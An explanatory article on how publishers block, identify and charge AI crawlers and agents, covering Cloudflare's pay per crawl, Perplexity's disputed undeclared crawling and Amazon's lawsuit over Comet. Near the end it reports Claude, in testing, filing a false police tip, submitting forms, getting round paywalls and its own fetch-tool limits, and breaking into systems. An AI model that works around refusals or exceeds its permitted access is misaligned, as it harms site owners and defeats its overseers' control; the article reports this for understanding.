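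If the site accepts the anchor, it gives the bot a credential for a limited number of requests. The bot uses this credential for the rest of its visit, because a full zero-knowledge proof for every page would take far more computation and bandwidth. The site can enforce the limit but can't link one request to another.

If 500 bots have registered with the anchor, the site can tell only that a request came from one of the 500. If it allows each bot 1,000 requests a day, it might receive 500,000 from the group, but no bot with a single endorsement can make more than 1,000. This protection depends on how hard it is to register. If each registration cost $100, an operator that wanted 10,000 requests a day could buy ten endorsements for $1,000.

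| What a publisher may want to do | Web Bot Auth signature | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that have joined a payment scheme | Yes | Yes |
| Show authenticated bots different pages from people | Yes | Yes |
| Admit or block one particular bot | Yes | No |
| Check whether a particular bot obeys robots.txt | Yes | No |

A publisher that has licensed its articles to one AI company needs signatures to recognize that company. Allen, Kini and Whiteside write in *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* that Cloudflare's pay per crawl system also works with Web Bot Auth. Anonymous credentials suit publishers mainly concerned about load, such as Wikimedia or Read the Docs, because they let a publisher limit each bot without knowing who runs it.

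The proposal is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it hasn't had significant security analysis. They also note that the scheme they build on seems to leave the site's identity out of the number in the proof, which could prevent a bot from using one endorsement at several sites. A site might also recognize a bot by its internet address, regardless of what the credential hides. The working group has taken the idea seriously enough to give it 40 minutes on its July 2026 meeting agenda, the same as Web Bot Auth (IETF, 2026).

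Anonymous credentials don't remove gatekeepers either. The anchor knows who its applicants are and can turn them away. Bot operators would also find it easiest to use a few anchors that most sites accept, which again concentrates the power to refuse. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large content delivery network could act as its own anchor. Such a network could no longer help a single customer block a particular price-comparison bot, but it could refuse to register the bot.

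The credential also only partly solves Gillmor's problem. A shop couldn't single out the Consumer Reports bot, but it could still show one price to every authenticated bot and another to people. To see what an anonymous shopper sees, the bot would have to present no credential and pass for an ordinary browser.

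## 2025 to 2026: default blocking and payment through HTTP 402

A publisher that can tell which company runs a crawler knows whom to bill, but the company has little reason to pay for pages it can take for free. Cloudflare let its customers block AI crawlers before it let them charge for access.

In July 2024 Cloudflare added a free setting that blocks AI bots across a whole site with one click. That September it released tools for seeing which crawlers visit a site, and a press release from Cloudflare (2025) mistakenly gives this later date for the blocking setting. By July 2025 more than a million customers had turned the setting on. Over roughly the same year, the share of Cloudflare's sites that GPTBot reached fell from 35% to 29%, even though it made many more requests. Cloudflare links the fall to customers' blocking.

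### What the July 2025 default covered

On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, but its own accounts of the change differ. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, wrote in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that the company was changing the default to block AI crawlers "unless they pay creators for their content". The press release describes a milder change, in which Cloudflare asks the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Cloudflare would block AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chose otherwise.

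According to these accounts, the default was a preset answer to a question at sign-up. It applied only to domains new to Cloudflare, and existing customers kept their settings. Owners could admit AI crawlers for free at any time. The default didn't cover Googlebot, so it didn't remove new sites from Google Search. Cloudflare's new defaults of September 2026 raised that problem. A crawler could pay to get past the block only if the owner had joined a separate payment trial.

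Prince wrote that "a majority of the world's leading publishers and AI companies" were making the change together. The press release lists many large publishers as supporters, including Condé Nast, Gannett and the Associated Press. The AI companies on the list are small ones such as ProRata AI and Linkup. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not listed.

On the same day, Cloudflare released an option to block AI bots only on the pages of a site that carry ads. Its software scans each page for the code that advertising networks use. The option suits a company that wants AI systems to read its support pages but loses money when they summarize its articles.

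Refusals have continued to grow. The share of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network that returned a 400-level error rose from 33.1% in January 2026 to 38.9% in October, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). Those errors include missing pages as well as refusals, so the increase is only a rough guide to how much refusals have grown.

### The ratios behind the decision

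Cloudflare justified the default with crawl-to-referral ratios, which divide the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch by the number of page visits that come from that company's platform. It identifies those visits using the browser's Referer header, which identifies the page that contained the link. The June 2025 figures in the first section, from 14 for Google to 73,000 for Anthropic, are crawl-to-referral ratios.

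Prince inferred from crawl-to-referral ratios that it was 750 times harder to get traffic from OpenAI than from "the Google of old", and 30,000 times harder from Anthropic. The ratios don't measure this, because they also depend on how often a crawler fetches pages. If a crawler starts to fetch every page twice as often, its ratio doubles, but the site gets the same number of visitors.

The ratios have also changed a great deal since then. The 2025 figures below come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). SEOmator, which sells search-optimization tools, took the 2026 figures from Cloudflare's public data.

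| Pages fetched per referral | Jan 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 71,283 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,656 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 201 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Google's crawl-to-referral ratio was unusually high in June 2025 and fell to 5.4 in July. Anthropic's ratio is now less than a hundredth of its June 2025 level, probably because Claude gained a web search feature that links to its sources. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than the traffic it sent to websites.

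The jump in OpenAI's ratio in October 2026 is mostly a measurement error. ChatGPT adds a tag to the links it shows, so SEOmator could count visits from ChatGPT to its website even when the Referer header was missing. In the week of September 13, 149 of 274 tagged visits had the header. In the week of October 18, only three of 601 did. ChatGPT was sending more people, but Cloudflare could no longer see where they came from. If ChatGPT's share of recorded referrals had stayed at its September level, OpenAI's October ratio would have been about 320 to 1, slightly better than the month before.

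A publisher can't assume that Cloudflare's network-wide figures apply to its own site. In October, Claude's recorded share of referrals across the network was more than double ChatGPT's, yet ChatGPT sent SEOmator's website about 87 times as many visits as Claude did. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare's dashboard for individual sites uses link tags instead of the Referer header, and that Microsoft offers a third version of the metric. A publisher that compares its own ratio with the published ones may therefore be comparing ratios measured in different ways.

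Still, the argument that AI crawlers cost far more to serve than they return was much stronger in mid-2025 than it is now, at least for Anthropic. In the first section's worked example, serving a page cost $0.00005 and a visit earned $0.02. At 73,000 fetches per referral, a site would spend $3.65 on serving Anthropic's crawlers for each visitor it got back. At 484 fetches, it would spend about $0.024, close to what the visit earned.

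### How a crawler pays for a page

Cloudflare launched its payment trial, pay per crawl, on the same day as default blocking. A publisher in the trial sets a price per page and chooses whether to admit each crawler for free, charge it or block it. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and adds a payment method. It also signs its requests with Web Bot Auth so that it isn't charged for anyone else's.

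Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the exchange. Suppose a newspaper charges one cent a page. The crawler first asks for a match report in the usual way (these samples leave out the signature):

```
GET /sport/final.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
```

Cloudflare's server returns a price instead of the page, using the status code that the web's designers reserved for payments in the 1990s:

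```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

If the price is acceptable, the crawler repeats the request and states the same amount:

```
GET /sport/final.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
```

The server then sends the page, with a header that confirms the charge:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

A crawler can skip the first step by putting a limit in its original request, such as "crawler-max-price: USD 0.02". It gets the page at once and pays only the newspaper's price of one cent. With a limit of half a cent, it would get a 402 reply instead of the page. An operator gains nothing by understating its limit, because a lower limit doesn't reduce the price and may keep the crawler from getting a page the operator wanted. That would change if publishers could see operators' limits and raise their prices to match.

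Cloudflare records a charge only when it delivers the page. It adds up each operator's charges and, according to a Cloudflare post, collects them as a single fee at the end of each day by card or bank transfer. It then pays the publishers, who manage their payments through Stripe. Cloudflare is the merchant of record, meaning it is legally the seller and handles the billing.

A publisher can also choose to charge a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account. The crawler gets no page, as if the publisher had blocked it, but its operator learns that the page is for sale. The publisher's existing security rules run first, so a crawler they block never receives a price.

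At first each site could set only one price. In December 2025 Cloudflare added custom prices and a list of participating sites that crawlers can download, according to its *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). Operators still pay for each fetch, however they use the page. At launch, Cloudflare said it had yet to work out separate licences for training, search and AI answers.

### Other ways to collect

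Pay per crawl works only for sites on Cloudflare's network and for operators that have registered there. The open protocol x402, which Cloudflare is developing with a coalition of more than 25 companies, lets a program pay a site it has never dealt with. The site's 402 reply contains its payment terms. The program then repeats the request with a payment attached, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar). *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) gives examples of the small sales this could allow, such as a few cents for a web search.

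Cloudflare's gateway, which uses x402 to charge for web pages, datasets and software tools, entered a closed beta on September 30, 2026. The first sellers include Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, and Stocktwits, a social network for investors (Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026)). Amazon had already added Coinbase's version of x402 to its content delivery network, CloudFront, in June, The Defiant reports. TollBit, the bot paywall company, lets publishers set a rate and collects it for them.

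Really Simple Licensing is a format in which publishers state licence terms that software can read, for example through a link in robots.txt. Like robots.txt, it depends on other systems for enforcement. The organization behind it, the RSL Collective, also offers to license publishers' work jointly. Membership is free, and AI companies would pay a royalty each time they use a member's work to generate an answer.

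| Scheme | Who sets the price | How the money is collected | What the payment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare pay per crawl | Publisher | Cloudflare bills the operator | One successful fetch |
| Cloudflare's x402 gateway | Seller | Stablecoin payment, which Cloudflare checks | One request for a page, dataset or tool |
| Amazon CloudFront | Publisher | Stablecoin payment through Coinbase's x402 | One request |
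| TollBit | Publisher | TollBit bills the operator | One fetch |
| RSL Collective | The collective and AI companies, by negotiation | The collective | Each AI output that uses the work |

Only the RSL Collective bargains for many publishers at once. In the other schemes, each publisher sets its own price, so rivals can still undercut one another.

### What publishers have been paid

The largest known payments come from directly negotiated contracts, such as the News Corp and Reddit deals described earlier. News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year. At a tenth of a cent per page, a publisher would have to sell 50 billion fetches a year to earn as much.

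Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. (IT Brief New Zealand dates them all to the past year, but Cloudflare's own report is the better source.) They argue that blocking gave publishers leverage by making content scarce. That is plausible, but they don't compare publishers that blocked with similar ones that didn't, and Google was already paying Reddit a year before the new default. They concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost.

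Their review gives no total for pay per crawl payments. In August 2026 Cloudflare was still inviting applications to the private beta. The AI companies it names as partners in its newer payment trials, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are small. Prince said in November 2026 that OpenAI instead pays for hints about when pages have changed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (2026). Such hints let a crawler fetch fewer pages by skipping those it already has.

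A small site would earn very little from these payments. If a site with 100,000 human page views a month matches the Known Agents estimates given earlier, AI bots make about 15,000 page fetches a month. Suppose the owner charges $0.001 per fetch, which is the lowest price for agents in Lohe's examples, though there it applies to file uploads. The site would earn $15 a month if every AI company paid for every fetch.

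It would probably earn much less. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the fetches by well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network are of pages that haven't changed. An operator that had to pay would try to avoid those fetches, and many operators would go without the pages rather than pay.

| Price per page | All 15,000 fetches | Half, without unchanged pages | A tenth of that half |
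|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $15 | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| $0.01 | $150 | $75 | $7.50 |
| $0.10 | $1,500 | $750 | $75 |

If human readers view two pages per visit and each visit earns $0.02, they bring the same site $1,000 a month. Crawlers would bring in close to that only if nearly every operator paid about ten cents a page.

A fall in fetches also raises the price per fetch that a publisher needs to cover its losses. A price based on last month's server logs may therefore be far too low once a bot's operator starts paying. In the first section's example, a charge of $0.00033 on each of a bot's 50,000 monthly fetches made up for what the bot cost the site. If the operator started paying and cut its fetches to 1,000, but the bot's answers kept just as many readers away, the publisher would have to charge about 1.4 cents per fetch, more than 40 times as much.

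### From pay per crawl to pay per use

Stephanie Cohen of Cloudflare said on the podcast The Rebooting Show that the company started with crawls because they are simple to count. But crawl counts are a poor measure of value. Conroy points out that a page crawled once may be cited in thousands of AI answers, while a page crawled repeatedly may never appear in one.

Suppose an AI company fetches a publisher's investigation once and uses it in 5,000 answers, and fetches an old archive page 500 times without using it in any answer. At one cent per crawl, the publisher earns one cent from the investigation and $5 from the archive page. At a tenth of a cent per use, it earns $5 from the investigation and nothing from the archive page.

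In July 2026 Cloudflare began to turn pay per crawl into pay per use with two trials. Ceramic.ai pays publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results, and tells them which queries led to their pages, which extracts it showed and how highly the pages ranked. You.com lets agents buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it, with no prior commitment. This is still payment for access, though the buyer is more likely to use what it buys.

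The Next Web (2026) describes the new model as paying publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Under the terms of Ceramic's trial, however, publishers earn a payment for appearing in an agent's search results, even though the agent may receive ten results and rely on only one.

Cloudflare opened a beta of pay per use on September 30. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). This gives up the main advantage of counting crawls, which is that Cloudflare can record every fetch from its customers' sites itself. It can't observe what happens inside an AI company's system. Southern notes in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) that the payments cover the uses that buyers report. A company that reported half of its uses would halve its bill, and publishers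 would find this hard to detect because one stored copy can supply any number of answers without another fetch.

Pay per use also changes which pages an AI company will prefer. Once the company has paid for a crawl, it can reuse the page at no extra cost, so it has no financial reason to avoid the best page it has. If it pays for every use, it saves money by choosing a free page that is nearly as good. Publishers who charge could therefore appear in fewer answers, even though their pages remain available.

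### Why prices may stay low

The most an AI company should be willing to pay for one fetch is roughly

k(v − w) − t

where k is the number of answers the copy will serve, v the value to the company of an answer that uses the page, w the value of the best answer it could give without it, and t the cost of making the purchase.

If a fetched copy of a page will be used in 200 answers and adds $0.0005 to the value of each, the fetch is worth ten cents, before subtracting the cost of making the purchase. Suppose a rival then publishes a free page that is almost as good, so that the paid page adds only $0.000004 per answer. The value of the fetch falls by more than 99%, to less than a tenth of a cent, even though the paid page has not changed.

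Competition among publishers can push the price even lower. If a rival stays open, a publisher may do better to admit the bot for free than to refuse it, as in the first section's example, and might even pay to be included. The collective bargaining that Peyronnet recommends would deprive the AI company of substitutes, which would lower w and make every page worth more.

Copies also weaken the publisher's position by reducing repeat sales. AI assistants can reuse stored pages, as TollBit's test showed, and a company collecting training data may need a page only once. Each such sale could be valuable because k is high. But a publisher that charges per crawl has to set the price before anyone knows how many answers the page will serve, and it gets no further payment if the page turns out to be popular.

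The cost of each purchase, t, matters much less than it did for the micropayments of the 1990s, because Cloudflare collects a single fee each day and x402 payments don't need a card.

Szabo raised a harder problem, which is that a buyer can't fully judge a page before paying for it. Suppose half of the pages on unfamiliar sites are worth two cents each to an AI company and half are worth nothing. A company that can't tell them apart should pay at most one cent per page. A publisher of good pages that needs 1.4 cents per page to make up for lost readers then won't sell, although both sides could gain from a sale. As these publishers drop out, the average page on offer gets worse, and AI companies have reason to lower the most they will pay again. A known name or a record of past purchases can prevent this, which helps established publishers more than new ones.

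### What can command a higher price

Stored copies of time-sensitive material quickly lose their value. An agent checking what investors are saying about a company right now can't use yesterday's page, so it has to buy the page again. This may be why Stocktwits was among the first sellers on Cloudflare's gateway. A publisher of such material can earn more from many small sales than from one large one. Each purchase covers only a few answers, so charging per fetch is close to charging per use.

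How long exclusive material goes without a substitute depends on what is exclusive about it. Copyright protects the wording of a news report but not the facts, so once a newspaper publishes a scoop, its rivals can report the same facts in their own words and let AI crawlers read their versions. A large forum such as Reddit stays hard to replace, and it can ask for a high annual fee for its whole collection of posts even though almost any single post would be worth very little.

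Specialist material may have few readers but can be worth a lot to each of them. Cloudflare gives the example of a research agent with a budget for sources for a legal brief. If a court decision in a paid database adds $20 to the brief's value, paying $1 to use it once is easy to justify. The publisher can make that sale without the page being used in thousands of answers, and You.com's trial is designed for such purchases.

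Prince has proposed pricing content by how much it adds to the information AI systems already have. He compares that information to a block of Swiss cheese and would pay most for work that fills a hole. In the formula above, this means paying for v − w instead of traffic, which would reward original reporting over another account of a press conference. But someone would have to measure what is missing, and the AI companies that know most about that are also the buyers. Once one publisher has supplied the missing information, a second newspaper that spent months confirming the same story might earn almost nothing for making the answer more reliable.

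## 2025 to 2026: agents that act for users, and who can see what they do

Cloudflare designed pay per crawl for companies that collect pages in bulk. A user-triggered agent is harder to classify because it makes each visit at one person's request. Agent companies argue that the visit is therefore that person's, and that people may open public pages with any software they like. Many site owners reply that a program has come instead of the person, and that it ignores the adverts, uses the server and may do something the person never asked for.

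Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) presents the case for companies that make agents. Perplexity says its agents fetch a page only to answer a question a user has just asked, and don't store the page or train on it. It compares them to a human assistant who looks something up, and warns of a "two-tiered internet" in which people can read a page only if infrastructure companies approve of their software.

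A human assistant, though, would still see the adverts on a newspaper's page. Lee and Becker treat an advert as a sign that the owner wanted a person to visit the page, which is why Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that it would block agents by default on new customers' pages that carry adverts.

### What an errand is worth to a newspaper and to a shop

Suppose 1,000 people want to know what a newspaper article says, and the newspaper earns two cents per visit. If they all visit, it earns $20. If they all send agents that return a summary, it earns nothing unless some people click through. The newspaper therefore earns more by blocking the agents if even a few of those people then visit the site themselves.

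A shop can earn money from an agent. If 1,000 people visit its site themselves, 30 might buy a kettle on which the shop makes $10, and promotions and paid placements might bring in another $100. Agents shopping for those people would ignore the promotions and compare prices at rival shops first. The cheapest shop might win 50 orders, including some that would have gone to its rivals, while a more expensive shop might win ten.

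| Earnings from 1,000 errands | People visit | Agents visit |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | $20 | $0 |
| Cheapest shop | $400 | $500 |
| More expensive shop | $400 | $100 |

The cheapest shop should admit agents. The more expensive shop does better by refusing them if more than a quarter of the 1,000 people would then come in person, because a quarter of $400 is $100. Record shops split in much the same way over BargainFinder in 1995.

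A very large shop can turn agents away without losing many sales, since many of its customers will come anyway, but a small shop may lose the order. Both also risk having to deal with a return when an agent orders the wrong item, a problem newspapers mostly don't face.

### Cloudflare's accusation and Perplexity's reply

In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read pages they had closed to it, both in robots.txt and at the server. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) describes Cloudflare's investigation. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

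According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity's bots first visited sites under their own names. When a site blocked them, more requests arrived that looked like they came from an ordinary browser. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million of these requests a day to Perplexity, across tens of thousands of domains, on top of 20 to 25 million declared requests from Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests as well, Perplexity answered from other sources and its answers became less specific. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

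The researchers repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. When the researchers removed that rule and served it a block page instead, it stopped again, and they saw no further attempts under another name.

Perplexity replied the next day that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the 3 million to 6 million requests to it. It said they came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity was responsible for fewer than 45,000 BrowserBase requests a day. It accused Cloudflare of obscuring its methods and seeking publicity. It also pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. According to Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*, Perplexity reframed the main accusation without disputing it.

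If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, the number of undeclared requests falls by about 99%. But that doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unpublicized domains that had blocked both of its declared bots. Something other than those bots must have fetched the pages, possibly one of the BrowserBase sessions Perplexity acknowledges using. Cloudflare's staff triggered fetching on request by asking about each site, so the test can't show that Perplexity was also crawling in bulk under a false name.

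Perplexity's defence is also much stronger for robots.txt, which doesn't clearly cover such visits, than for server blocks. When a site returns an error to Perplexity-User, its owner has clearly refused that particular agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon took the same company, Perplexity, to court three months later. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can carry out tasks on websites, such as ordering from a shop where the user has an account. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how the assistant shops. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

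Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law at issue between hiQ and LinkedIn, and under California's equivalent.

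Amazon had an advantage over LinkedIn under the reasoning in hiQ's case, because Amazon's customers need a password to reach their accounts. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

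Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case. Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026) reports that Amazon called the assistant "a textbook violation" of both laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

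On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the customer accesses them using Perplexity's tool. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges also found that the public interest favoured Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

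Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. These decisions concerned only the preliminary injunction, so they didn't settle Amazon's claims.

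Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the August decision an early and influential guidepost for retailers considering legal action against agents, but its reach may be limited. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the court confined its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents or for other kinds of legal claim. The court's reasoning also seems to depend on Comet's design, in which the user's own computer visits the retailer's site. If an agent ran on its maker's servers and logged in from there, a judge could more easily find that the maker itself was gaining access.

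The court also did not order Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon may still try to block the assistant, but it has to recognize Comet first, and Perplexity has declined to make Comet easy to recognize.

### What four companies promise

The four companies' policies on robots.txt now differ as follows.

| Operator | Agent | Follows robots.txt? | What it shows a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | Its own name |
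| Google | Google-Agent | Generally not | Its own name, and a signature on some requests |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Its own name |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not | Its own name |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In August 2025, Cloudflare cited ChatGPT-User as an example of good behaviour, but that December OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. A publisher who still relies on Cloudflare's test would overestimate how well robots.txt controls ChatGPT-User.

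These policies cover agents that fetch pages under their own names, but they help less with agents that operate a person's browser. Lee and Becker give the examples of Gemini and Claude driving Chrome, and Comet's assistant works in a similar way. TollBit reports that Comet's requests look like those of someone using Chrome at home. A newspaper's server therefore couldn't apply a rule against Perplexity-User to Comet.

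### Whether refusals make agents harder to see

If sites refuse every agent that identifies itself, an operator can gain by not identifying its agents, and the sites then know less about who visits them. Suppose declared agents make 1,000 visits a month to a site, and the owner starts to refuse them. If the operators behind half of those visits stop declaring their agents, the log will show 500 refusals and 500 extra visits that look human. The owner may well conclude that the block has cut agent traffic by half and that more people are reading the site.

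Two episodes involving Perplexity suggest that some operators respond this way. Cloudflare reports that in its test, undeclared requests followed after declared ones were blocked. In the Comet case, Perplexity knew that Amazon objected and declined to use a label that would mainly have gotten its assistant blocked. But an agent may also use Chrome's name just so that pages display properly. Operators also don't all react the same way, since ChatGPT-User stopped when Cloudflare blocked it.

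Wider surveys show that undeclared automation is common. Akamai's *AI Pulse* reports that scrapers built to evade detection produce nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Akamai sells defences against both, and the evasive scrapers it counts may be unrelated to AI, since companies also scrape rivals' prices. TollBit describes firms that rent browsers to AI developers' agents, whose visits publishers can't tell from human ones. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index also look like Chrome to the websites they visit.

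None of these figures shows that blocking caused the concealment. Each describes a single point in time, and a product might look like Chrome because its developers built it on Chrome's open-source code. A better test would resemble Cloudflare's but cover many operators. Researchers could set up similar sites, admit declared agents on half of them and refuse those agents on the other half. They would then ask each company's agent about every site and count the undeclared visits. The visits would be easy to attribute because nobody else would know the sites existed.

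Refusals probably push some operators to conceal their agents, particularly when a site's content or customers matter a lot to them. It is not yet known how much of the undeclared traffic this explains.

### When it pays to declare an agent

Cloudflare's answer is to reward bots for honesty. Lee and Becker want a web in which being open about what a bot does "earns you more access, not less", backed by the threat of losing trusted status. Whether this works depends heavily on how many sites admit agents that identify themselves.

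Suppose an agent needs one page from each of 100 sites. Twenty of the sites, about Cloudflare's share of web domains, use a network that blocks any operator it catches hiding its agents. The other 80 can't recognize a hidden agent. If 40 of the 100 sites refuse declared agents, a declared agent gets 60 pages, while a hidden one still gets 80 after the network catches it. If only ten sites refuse declared agents, a declared agent gets 90 pages, so an operator that expects to be caught does better by declaring its agent.

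So each site that turns away all declared agents slightly weakens the incentive for agents to declare themselves anywhere. A site can have good reasons to refuse them, as the newspaper in the earlier example does, and still make the problem worse for others. Selective admission does less harm because it gives agents a reason to declare themselves. A newspaper could, for example, let declared agents read its support pages and headlines but not its articles.

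The reward also matters more to some operators than to others. OpenAI has a lot of traffic that depends on sites' goodwill, while a new company that sites would refuse anyway has little goodwill to protect. Lee and Becker acknowledge a related problem with search, where established companies get access through mixed-use crawlers, which gives newcomers a reason to be evasive.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed a more informative label, an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information about the system. People could use it to decide whether to deal with an agent, and investigators could use it to find whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues think such identifiers are most warranted where AI systems can have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people. A Web Bot Auth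 signature can't identify an individual session. But either kind of identifier helps only if the agent presents it, and the incentives in the example above apply to both.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 case shows that a site may notice little even when an agent leaves a written record. On July 18, during testing at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form for one of the murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

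The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched the site's records and found the tip, which was marked as spam and had never reached the department.

The site had therefore stored the evidence, but the police had no reason to look for it or to suspect that an AI system had written the tip. Because the tip was labeled as spam, investigators did not follow a false lead, but it was also less likely that anyone would ask where the message came from. Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude because it had run the test. If agents' submissions routinely included their operator's name, the police could have searched for them without waiting for a call.

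Two days after that call, Anthropic published a report on this and similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
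- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool.

How much a site's operator could notice probably varies across these groups. Commands on a server may leave traces that an administrator would recognize as an intrusion. A completed form looks like any other, so when Claude in one case submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before that step, the agency had no obvious way to know that the sender had meant to stop. In the last group, the limits were part of Anthropic's tool, so the operator of the site Claude reached may have had nothing unusual to see.

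Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each government agency involved. It didn't name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considers these cases much less serious than the security breaches it disclosed in July. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Claude models broke into three organizations' systems in those earlier cases, and that two of the three told Anthropic they hadn't previously detected the break-ins. Three organizations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and companies like Anthropic disclose only the break-ins they find themselves.

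These cases come from testing and internal use, so they aren't evidence that blocking leads companies to hide their agents. But they complicate the argument, which treats concealment as the operator's choice. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A paywall or a "403 Forbidden" error is such a restriction, so an operator might sincerely promise to respect refusals and still run an agent that sometimes doesn't. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

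## 2025 to 2026: Google's combined crawler and the dispute over separating its uses

A newspaper can block GPTBot or Claude-User and keep the readers it gets from Google, but it would lose those readers by blocking Googlebot, because Google uses the same crawl for ordinary search results, the AI answers above them and some AI training. Until 2026, publishers had no good way to keep a normal place in the results while keeping their content out of the AI answers.

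### The price of refusing Googlebot

Suppose Google's ordinary links would send a site 10,000 visits a month if there were no AI answers. The answers keep 3,000 of those visits away and send 200 through their own links. At two cents a visit, the site has these choices:

| Choice | Visits from Google | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Googlebot for every use | 7,200 | $144 |
| Refuse Googlebot | 0 | $0 |
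| Leave only the AI answers, and the readers return | 10,000 | $200 |
| Leave only the AI answers, and Google answers from a rival's page | 7,000 | $140 |

AI answers cost the site $56 a month, but blocking Googlebot would cost it $144, so its publisher admits the crawler. That would still be the better choice if the answers kept away 9,000 visits instead of 3,000. Cloudflare argues that publishers in general are in this position and have to accept AI Overviews and AI Mode because they can't afford to block Googlebot.

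The last two rows show that a separate opt-out earns the site $56 if readers come back and loses it $4 if they don't. That may be why so few sites had opted out of AI Overviews a week after Google allowed it in August 2026.

### What Google's controls cover

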